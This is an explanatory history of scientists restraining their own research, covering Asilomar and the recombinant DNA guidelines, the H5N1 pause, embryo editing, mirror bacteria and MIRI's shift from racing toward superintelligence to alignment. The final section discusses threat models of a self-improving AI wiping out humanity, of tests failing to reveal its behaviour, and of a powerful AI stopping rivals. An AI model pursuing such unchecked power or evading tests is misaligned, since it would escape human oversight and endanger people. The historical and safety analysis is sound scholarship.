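These results were reassuring about the accident people had feared most, in which someone swallows bacteria escaped from a dish. Critics pointed to the infections from phages, which gave polyoma a route into mice that it did not have in nature. The experiments also covered only one virus in one animal. They might have been done sooner under looser rules, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for this kind of work. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were.

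Biologists also pointed to the lack of accidents. In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter, saying that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". That is less evidence than it sounds. If each study independently has a probability *p* of causing noticeable harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies is (1 − *p*)^250, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1.2 per cent. So the record made a risk much above 1 per cent per study unlikely, but it could not rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster. It was also little help in judging the risk of cancers that might take decades to appear. The biological evidence about K-12 was a better reason for confidence.

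### Why did the NIH loosen the rules?

| Date | Evidence | Rules, politics and business |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Little direct evidence | NIH issues its guidelines; Herbert Boyer co-founds Genentech; drug companies seek changes to the rules |
| June 1977 | Falmouth meeting | Bills pending in Congress |
| December 1978 | | First major loosening, mainly for work with *E. coli* |
| March 1979 | Polyoma results published | |
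| January 1980 | | Nearly all experiments moved to the lowest level of concern |
| October 1980 | | Genentech's shares double in value on their first day of trading |
| 1981–82 | | Most remaining restrictions relaxed |

The usual explanation is that the NIH loosened the rules as the risk proved to be small. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues instead that the evidence remained too uncertain throughout these years to dictate any particular policy. Researchers wanted to avoid legislation, companies wanted to sell products, and governments worried about falling behind other countries. On her account, these pressures produced a consensus that the evidence did not yet support.

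Wright's case is strongest for 1977. Gorbach's summary of the Falmouth meeting reached Washington long before the full proceedings appeared, and scientists used it to argue against legislation before the polyoma tests were finished. Berg's 1978 draft called the earlier fears exaggerated and legislation unnecessary. Some doubters may have kept quiet to protect their careers. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), a hostile book review, reports that the Harvard biologist Ursula Goodenough dropped out of the controversy because she "didn't want to lay [her] head on this particular block". It also quotes Rowe as saying "You're dead if you don't do it" about what the research meant to young molecular geneticists.

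Fear of legislation explains the timing of the rule changes less well. The threat from the bills was greatest in 1977, but the NIH did not substantially loosen the rules that year. Walters suggests that Congress and an activist health secretary may have slowed the revision. The 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revising them, so even a proposal to relax them could look like a violation. The threat of a law seems to have led scientists to call the work safe sooner, but it also seems to have delayed the NIH in acting on their judgment.

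The influence of commercial pressure is harder to date. Genentech went public after the two biggest rounds of loosening, so the excitement that followed cannot explain them. But companies had wanted weaker rules since 1976, and by early 1978 Berg could point to laboratory-made genes for human hormones as proof of the technique's value. Commerce may have mattered more in 1981 and 1982, when there was a biotechnology industry to protect.

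The order in which the NIH relaxed the rules fits the evidence better. The agency started with *E. coli*, which scientists understood best, and went much further in January 1980, ten months after the polyoma paper. Rowe sat on the advisory committee, so its members could have heard his results before they were published.

Comparing Britain with the United States does not settle why the rules were relaxed. Britain's advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then converged with it again. Wright attributes the convergence to pressure for deregulation and fears about competitiveness. But the British had the same experimental results as the Americans, so they might have relaxed their rules without that pressure.

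Leading biologists probably declared the work safe before they had tested it properly. The NIH relaxed its rules without abandoning them, and slowly enough for some test results to come in first. Walters recalls that making the guidelines nonmandatory was only a proposal, although Distillations says it happened in 1981. Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, who chaired the advisory committee, relaxed the guidelines further but rejected a purely voluntary code. The NIH still makes compliance a condition of funding.

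### Who regretted the alarm?

James Watson was the first to regret the moratorium. He had signed the 1974 letter and suggested using it to announce an international meeting, partly to keep the delay short. When he called for an end to the moratorium at Asilomar, Singer asked what had changed in six months. Very little had, and Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks. He later said he had been a "jackass" to sign. By 1977 he was calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and comparing the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

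Watson was right that the danger was small, but he had decided so before either the Falmouth meeting or the polyoma experiments. He may have judged the risk better than his colleagues, or he may have been impatient with rules that obstructed research he cared about.

Others changed their minds later, when there was more evidence. By early 1979 Singer worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly and that its committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported abolishing the committee and making the rules voluntary.

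Berg was less certain about what he had started. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he had regrets, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. The threat of legislation faded, so he never published his 1978 letter. As he grew older he became proud of Asilomar, saying that "we bungled things" but "we built some sort of edifice."

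Molecular biologists learned to handle microbes more safely, one lasting benefit that Berg himself emphasised. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. The precautions might not have been enough if the danger had been real. The Asilomar compromise depended largely on weakened bacteria, which Grace found were hardier than scientists had believed.

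### The rules in 2026

By about 1982 the advisory committee had mostly finished the work Asilomar planned for it, and universities' biosafety committees handled the rest. The guidelines are still in force. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, if an institution receives NIH support for this kind of research, the guidelines cover all such research there, including projects funded by others.

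The NIH has kept adding to the rules on recombinant DNA. NIH (2024) introduced requirements for laboratory work on gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Since June 2025, biosafety committees have had to post their meeting minutes publicly (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

The NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. It began a review in September 2025, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy on "biohazards" in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would cover microbes that cause human disease, whether or not anyone has altered their genes, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread in the brain). It would apply at any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose. The public could comment until 19 October, and by early December the NIH had not announced a final version.

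The draft is stricter than the guidelines in some ways and looser in others. According to a comparison in NIH (2026), institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. But a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, and genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. Committees could also lower the containment level for moderately dangerous microbes without asking the NIH, which they cannot do now. Oversight would depend less on whether scientists have joined DNA from different organisms and more on whether the result could hurt people. Companies that take no NIH money could still ignore the policy, as they could in 1976, though the NIH encourages them to follow it.

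In February 2025, scientists and scholars met at Asilomar for a 50th-anniversary summit, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that they spent three months drafting and endorsing 27 separate "entreaties". They did not try to agree on one statement as their predecessors had. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10 per cent of attendees, so it could be published even if most of them had not endorsed it.

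The entreaties contain no joint verdict on whether scientists can regulate themselves. Several address topics that the 1975 conference left out or barely considered. One condemns biological weapons, and another suggests ways to assess the risks of releasing engineered organisms into the environment. A third, on AI and biology, proposes sorting AI models into tiers by risk, like laboratory safety levels, but warns that this would not be enough by itself.

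The discussions of AI included a recent case in which voluntary restraint failed. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of its release, a user added the missing data and posted the altered model online.

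## Could later biologists repeat the 1974 moratorium?

Biologists have tried at least three times since Asilomar to hold back their own field. In 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In 2015 some of the people who developed modern gene editing asked colleagues not to use it to make babies. In December 2024 a group that included scientists who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria said nobody should build them.

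### The influenza pause

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin announced that they had made versions that spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December the US government, advised by its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the two papers in case somebody misused them.

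On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) mentions that they partly copied the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier, who said "It's a pity that it has come to this," admitted that he and the other initiators were worried that governments might stop the research.

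The influenza researchers' pause was hardly a shift, because their priorities had not changed. Paul Berg and his colleagues stopped in 1974 because they did not know whether their experiments were safe. The influenza researchers, who had already made the viruses people feared, assured the public that their laboratories were secure and said they were pausing to explain the benefits of the work and give governments time to review it.

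The attempt at secrecy failed in March 2012, when the advisory board reversed itself and voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Both papers were out by June. The pause on experiments lasted longer than planned because a World Health Organization meeting in February had recommended continuing it until the authorities settled the safety conditions. By October the three scientists who had started the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

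Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. They told colleagues not to restart the work in the United States, or anywhere with US funding, until the US government had reached a decision. Fouchier therefore planned to resume only the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait.

*Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) justified resuming the experiments partly by arguing that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. This resembles the race argument that a less careful rival will build a technology if we don't, except that here the danger would arise naturally. It is a good reason to study the virus, but it does not show that these experiments prevent more harm than they risk, which would require estimates of both.

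No independent analysis had been done when the influenza researchers ended their moratorium. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the decision "premature and irresponsible" for this reason, and an editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an analysis was still missing. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka but worried that less careful laboratories might follow their published work. The biologists of the 1970s at least had the Falmouth meeting and some test results before they relaxed most of their rules. The influenza researchers had a year of meetings, which Ebright complained were dominated by hand-picked panellists and people involved in the work.

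### How the government took over

The U.S. government started the next pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. People call such experiments "gain-of-function" research. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) gives as background a series of safety breaches that year, in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. The government also encouraged scientists with existing funding to stop voluntarily, and promised to compare the experiments with potentially safer ways of learning the same things (U.S. Government, 2014).

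Officials hoped to have a new policy within a year, but it took them more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Before deciding on funding, the health department would have a multidisciplinary panel examine any proposed work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that could both spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness.

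The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the question because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it had proposed a broader version the year before. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for work that might be dangerous. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

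The latest policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, if serious harm to society could result. An independent board must review projects that only might do this. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But privately funded researchers at institutions that take no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop them.

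Even people who wanted tighter control are uneasy about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

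Fouchier and his colleagues had hoped that a short pause would keep governments from intervening. American scientists now face much broader limits than they set themselves in 2012. The pandemic probably contributed far more to this than the way the researchers ended the pause. But the researchers had not produced an independent risk assessment, which might have helped them defend the work later.

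### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna helped develop it, and by 2015 laboratories all over the world were using it. Most medical uses change cells that a patient will not pass on. But if a scientist edits an embryo that grows into a person, that person's children can inherit the change. Researchers had already edited mouse and monkey embryos.

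In January 2015 Doudna met other scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. David Baltimore and Berg, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were there. Two months later, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to edit embryos for reproduction, even in countries where it might be legal, while society discussed the implications. The paper supported continued laboratory research, partly to learn how often CRISPR changes DNA in the wrong place.

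They acted because CRISPR had become cheap and easy enough for anyone who knew molecular biology to use. They also worried that even a correct edit might have unforeseen effects, because scientists understand only part of how genes cause disease. Several of them, including Doudna, had founded or advised gene-editing companies, but the appeal would not have hurt those companies much because it did not cover agriculture or ordinary medicine.

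*Don't edit the human germ line* (2015), another appeal from the same month, raised a problem that better tools would not solve. Parents would have to consent on behalf of their descendants, and it was unclear what information could prepare them to do so. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The organisers, who again included Baltimore, Berg and Doudna, also wanted a continuing forum with members from many countries and walks of life (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues, in *On Human Gene Editing*).

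In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from infecting his children. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born.

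The 2015 appeals could not stop someone like He Jiankui, who had the tool, willing couples and enough money, and did not need the approval of the scientists who had met in Napa. The appeals may still have had some effect, since most scientists who could have done the same thing did not. But most countries also banned it, so it is hard to tell how many held back because colleagues had asked them to.

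In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for an explicit moratorium. The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had developed CRISPR with Doudna, but Doudna and Baltimore did not sign. Governments would promise to allow no edited births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice and held a debate. Governments never adopted the plan, although a third international summit in 2023 again opposed making edited babies.

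By 2025 some companies wanted to edit embryos, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million for research. In May of that year three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members treat living patients, so they had reason to fear that another scandal would damage their own work. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

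Origin Genomics is in effect trying to meet one of the conditions that scientists set in 2015, that embryo editing be shown to be safe. Careful experiments could show whether it is. Another condition was broad agreement in society, which experiments can't establish, and the summit organisers never said how anyone would judge it. If the safety evidence becomes good, the remaining case for restraint will rest on this much vaguer condition.

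### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one because all the molecules would have to reverse together, but chemists can already make some large mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA.

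The danger comes from the way living things recognise each other. Immune systems detect bacteria with molecules that fit particular shapes, much as a glove fits one hand. They also cut up foreign proteins as a step towards making antibodies, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep growing. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

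In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Experiments on mirror proteins support one part of this argument, but the rest is inference because nobody has made a mirror bacterium. It would have trouble feeding, since much of the available food would have the wrong handedness, but the scientists replied that many common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

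Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. She changed course in 2023 after studying the risks in detail, and co-wrote the warning with 37 others. Some of them had also hoped to make mirror bacteria eventually, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They worked through the question with immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, who knew things that cell builders had little reason to know. These discussions, rather than any accident or new experiment, seem to have changed their minds.

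Adamala and her colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. They rejected using weakened bacteria, the compromise that had allowed recombinant DNA research to resume. A weakened mirror bacterium might escape through evolution or human error, and once one existed, others could more easily make a version without the safeguards.

The scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria were giving up fairly little. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. The warning therefore didn't cover that research or most work on building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules.

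Scientists disagree about whether to ban mirror life now, according to 虎嗅网. Two scientists who helped write the warning about it said in Think Global Health that it is 10 to 30 years away, so a rule written now may fit the eventual technology badly. The group behind the warning also wants to stop anyone making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but a badly written limit could get in the way of useful chemistry. These objections are stronger against detailed regulation than against simply refusing to fund mirror bacteria. James Smith, who also helped write the warning, told 80,000 Hours that making mirror life might cost $500 million to $1 billion, so funders could probably prevent it for now by refusing to pay.

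In July 2026 the US government, the largest public funder, adopted a policy that classes the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous research and bars federal agencies from supporting it. The policy does not mention sets of mirror genes and proteins, and it does not bind private donors. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have also taken up the subject, and participants in the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar published an entreaty on it. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror life by law.

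### Why the three attempts turned out differently

| | H5N1 influenza | Heritable gene editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How close it was** | Researchers had already made the viruses | Done in mice and monkeys | At least a decade away |
| **Who could do it** | Specialised laboratories in a few countries | Many laboratories and clinics | Nobody yet |
| **Useful work without the risky step** | Some, but not the experiments the researchers most wanted | Nearly all medical uses | Nearly all known uses |
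| **Result so far** | Researchers resumed after a year | One known breach, then companies | No known breach; US funding ban |

Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the small size of the field explains much of why Asilomar worked. In 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of research, he told Michigan Public in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. He Jiankui's experiment fits this explanation well, but the influenza pause fits it less well. Few laboratories did that work, and they apparently kept to the pause, but they ended it without an independent assessment of the risk.

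The influenza researchers had more to lose by stopping. They wanted to know which changes let H5N1 spread between mammals, and they believed they had to make viruses with those changes to find out. A permanent halt would have ended that line of research. Adamala, by contrast, could give up mirror cells and go on building other kinds of cells. Most gene-editing researchers could also do nearly everything they wanted without making gene-edited babies, which probably helped them hold back. He Jiankui was an exception because he wanted to make such babies.

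Timing also mattered, perhaps mostly because of money. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian of science Cobb (2025) argues that people must debate a technology before it is commercialised, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. He attended the 2025 Asilomar meeting and noticed that participants discussed mirror life at length but did not debate editing human embryos and hardly debated gain-of-function research, which the organisers had wanted to cover. Mirror life may have been easier to discuss because nobody could create it yet.

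Mirror life may not stay out of reach. Adamala and her colleagues, who support research on building ordinary cells from non-living parts, expect that once someone can build a whole bacterium this way, the same method could work with mirror-image parts. Scientists who refrain from making mirror life will then be giving up something they could make.

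## Why did people who wanted to hasten superhuman AI turn to making it safe?

Like mirror life today, superhuman AI was far out of reach when some of the people who hoped to create it began to fear it. These singularitarians took their name from the "singularity", the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word, and thought nobody could predict what would follow the singularity.

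Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, left the fullest record of such a change of mind. In a 1998 email, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described reading Vinge's idea in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. At 17, he announced a web page that gave an "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

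By January 2000, Yudkowsky had a detailed plan to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself (*The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist first. This was a race argument in which the rival was another technology. He hoped that open-source programmers and a new AI industry would share the work and that Silicon Valley millionaires would help pay for it. If governments regulated AI, he was prepared to fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

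Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. In a history of its strategy, MIRI (2024) says that it first tried to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

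### The argument for building it quickly

Yudkowsky reconstructed his early reasoning in a series of blog posts in 2008. The version he gives in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* goes roughly like this:

1. Either some outcomes are truly better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so we can ignore this possibility.
3. If some are, people have argued for thousands of years about which, so we probably need a superintelligence to find out.
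4. A superintelligence that finds out what is right will do it.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

The second premise relies on expected value. Let *p* be the chance that some outcomes are truly better, and *G* the gain from building a superintelligence if they are. The expected value of building one is *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero, so building looks right even if *p* is tiny, as long as *G* is positive. The fourth premise made *G* positive.

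He had believed the fourth premise since his teens. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces it to adults who told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was plainly false, since nobody can explain a prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, and concluded that a superintelligence would be supremely moral. In an email to other singularitarians, Yudkowsky (2004) still thought he had been right about humans, but said defending the point had predisposed him to be wrong about AI.

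### Which premise he gave up

His first doubt, in 2000, was about the second premise. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls realising that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. If such preferences count, the second term in the calculation changes from zero to (1 − *p*) × (−*L*), where *L* is the loss to people whom the AI might kill. A large enough loss could outweigh the gain.

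Yudkowsky saw this as a small flaw in a nearly perfect argument. He tried to fix it by designing a fallback morality for the AI, and so had to think for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the long technical document that resulted in 2001, described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. "Friendly AI" was his name for the goal of what researchers now call alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

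Safety had become an extra design task, but Yudkowsky's plans hardly changed. As he admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he dropped the open-source project but still wanted to start coding as soon as the Singularity Institute had enough money. He also repeated his old arguments against government control of technology. Because he now had a contingency plan, he could admit a 10 and then a 20 per cent chance that he had been wrong without having to rethink the whole project.

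He gave up the fourth premise in 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical device that forced certain outcomes without having thoughts or wishes. Until then he had treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The device gave him a third example, and he looked for what the three had in common. He decided that each was an "optimization process", something that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

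He now imagined an optimizing AI as having two separate parts. One part models which actions lead to which outcomes, and the other, a rule called a utility function, scores the outcomes. A better model helps the AI get higher scores, but it doesn't change how the rule scores outcomes. He had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it, but he no longer saw any reason to believe that.

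He later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997, as far as the design made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He still believed that a superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but he no longer expected that power to be used well, so the prospect that had once made him hurry now alarmed him.

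These people changed their minds because of an argument. No experiment or accident contributed, and none involving the AIs of the time could have provided meaningful evidence. The argument is a good reason to think that a very capable AI *could* have almost any goal. It is much less useful for predicting which goals the AIs people build are likely to have, and most of the later disagreement has been about that.

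The story also depends heavily on Yudkowsky's memory. He wrote it down about six years later, admitted he was unsure of the order of events and even the year, and said that people who were there had already corrected him once. The institute's own history is consistent with his account, since it dates the move to alignment to around 2003.

### "I'm not ready to write code"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says that in late 2002 he realised he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build an AI safely. He found this hard partly because it lowered his status. Other researchers and the public respected people who had code, or who said they could write it if somebody paid them, but had little respect for someone who intended to build a superintelligence and was still working out how.

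He also rejected the race argument against slowing down for safety, which he had once used. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone. He suspected that his colleagues could easily imagine a rival beating them, which happens to researchers all the time, but found it much harder to imagine their own mistake causing billions of deaths.

A commenter on the post ridiculed the idea that only great self-restraint was keeping Yudkowsky and his colleagues from writing the code. The jibe is unkind but partly fair, because nobody in 2002 knew how to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave up a plan and some standing rather than a working technology. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 also found it easier to renounce while they doubted it would work. But in 2000 Yudkowsky had believed he could finish within ten years, so he probably felt he was giving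 up a great deal.

### Twenty years of planning to build a safe one

Yudkowsky concluded in 2002 that he should not build a superintelligence *yet*. In 2004 he told the mailing list that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together" a self-improving AI, which he expected to be easier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he tried to define the Friendly AI's objective, which was roughly to do what humanity would want if people were better informed and thought more clearly.

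So he kept the race argument after he changed his mind. The rival was now a careless AI project, and the solution was for a careful one to finish first. Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1939.

The table combines the institute's 2024 account of its main efforts, the missions it reported on its tax forms, and its later strategy statements.

| Period | Main effort | Stated position on building superhuman AI |
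|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Reaching smarter-than-human AI quickly | Build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem | The same |
| About 2006–2012 | Communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking | Build a safe, self-modifying AI; from 2010, develop the theory of one |
| From 2013 | Mathematical research on alignment | Build one only "as necessary" |
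| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering | A careful project should build a limited, aligned AI to end the period of greatest danger |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | Governments should halt progress towards it |

The institute's founding mission already included the word "Friendly", even though the institute later said it began by assuming a superintelligence would be moral. Both could be true of 2000, when Yudkowsky was adding a fallback morality to his plan but still thought the plan hardly needed one.

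The institute had changed less by 2013 than its new wording suggests. That October, Yudkowsky described its approach to Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He allowed that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but he expected only a project built around safety from the start to succeed.

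Steinhardt doubted that developers had to build safety in from the ground up, and thought more safety research would let them add it later. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its parts, such as a vision system. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about vision systems but worried about an AI that could rewrite itself, because one bad change might permanently alter its purpose. He also distrusted testing, because 10,000 successes in simulation include no trials in the real world, and a superintelligence would be able to do things that no earlier test had covered.

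### Objections from people who shared the goal

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, raised a more practical objection in 2008 in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win the race.

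Another commenter replied that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that ended in disaster. That is a good reason not to launch an unsafe AI, but it does not solve Legg's problem, which is that a theory of safety finished too late cannot stop somebody else's unsafe AI. Legg's forecast has held up well. In December 2020 the institute's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and companies have since built far more capable systems without the kind of theory he wanted. But this supports Legg's forecast more than his strategy, since the institute could accept the forecast and conclude that everyone should stop.

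Ben Goertzel disagreed with the institute about the size of the danger. He was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and in 2008 the institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build human-level AI. When he wrote about OpenCog online, people influenced by the institute told him that creating such an AI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone. He replied in October 2010 with an essay on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the essay.

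Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so he put it together himself from four claims:

- **Most possible minds would not care about humans.** He found this plausible but was not convinced.
- **Human values are fragile,** so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose any respect for them. He thought values were robust, since they had already changed a great deal over history.
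- **An AI could improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it.** He thought this was possible, but only after an AI had clearly matched a very intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.
- **A sudden leap would probably end in disaster unless the AI was provably safe.** He thought nobody knew enough to estimate this.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would depend on assumptions about physics that might be wrong, and on an exact definition of safety that nobody had. He wanted to build simple AIs first, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study how they behaved and then decide collectively what to do next, which might include a pause. He argued that waiting for a perfect theory would also lead to deaths, because advanced AI could help cure diseases.

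One reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about values. The main worry was that programmers would fail to put human values into the AI in the first place, because those values are more complicated than programmers realise. The two sides did not disagree about what they wanted. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, started by agreeing that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel also accepted that an uncontrolled explosion of intelligence could destroy everything people value, but he did not think it was likely.

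Events since then have partly supported Goertzel. AI has become much more capable over many years, without one early system suddenly taking over, and researchers have learned a lot by studying the systems they built. As the last step, he imagined humanity stopping to decide what to do next once it had better evidence, but companies have competed to build stronger systems while researchers were still gathering that evidence.

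Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same online discussions, agreed that the danger was serious but opposed the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. He later recalled arguing against it as early as 2004. He thought a small team trying to build an AI powerful enough to change the world would face safety problems it might not notice, so being more careful than its rivals could not make the plan safe. He preferred to delay AI and use the time to increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection.

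In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would take at least $100 million a year to get started and hardly anyone was interested, while computers kept getting faster. The institute later scaled back its plan from an AI that would run the long-term future to a limited one that could do a specific task, such as preventing others from building a dangerous superintelligence. A team would then have fewer things to get right, but would still have to trust a very powerful AI the first time they used it.

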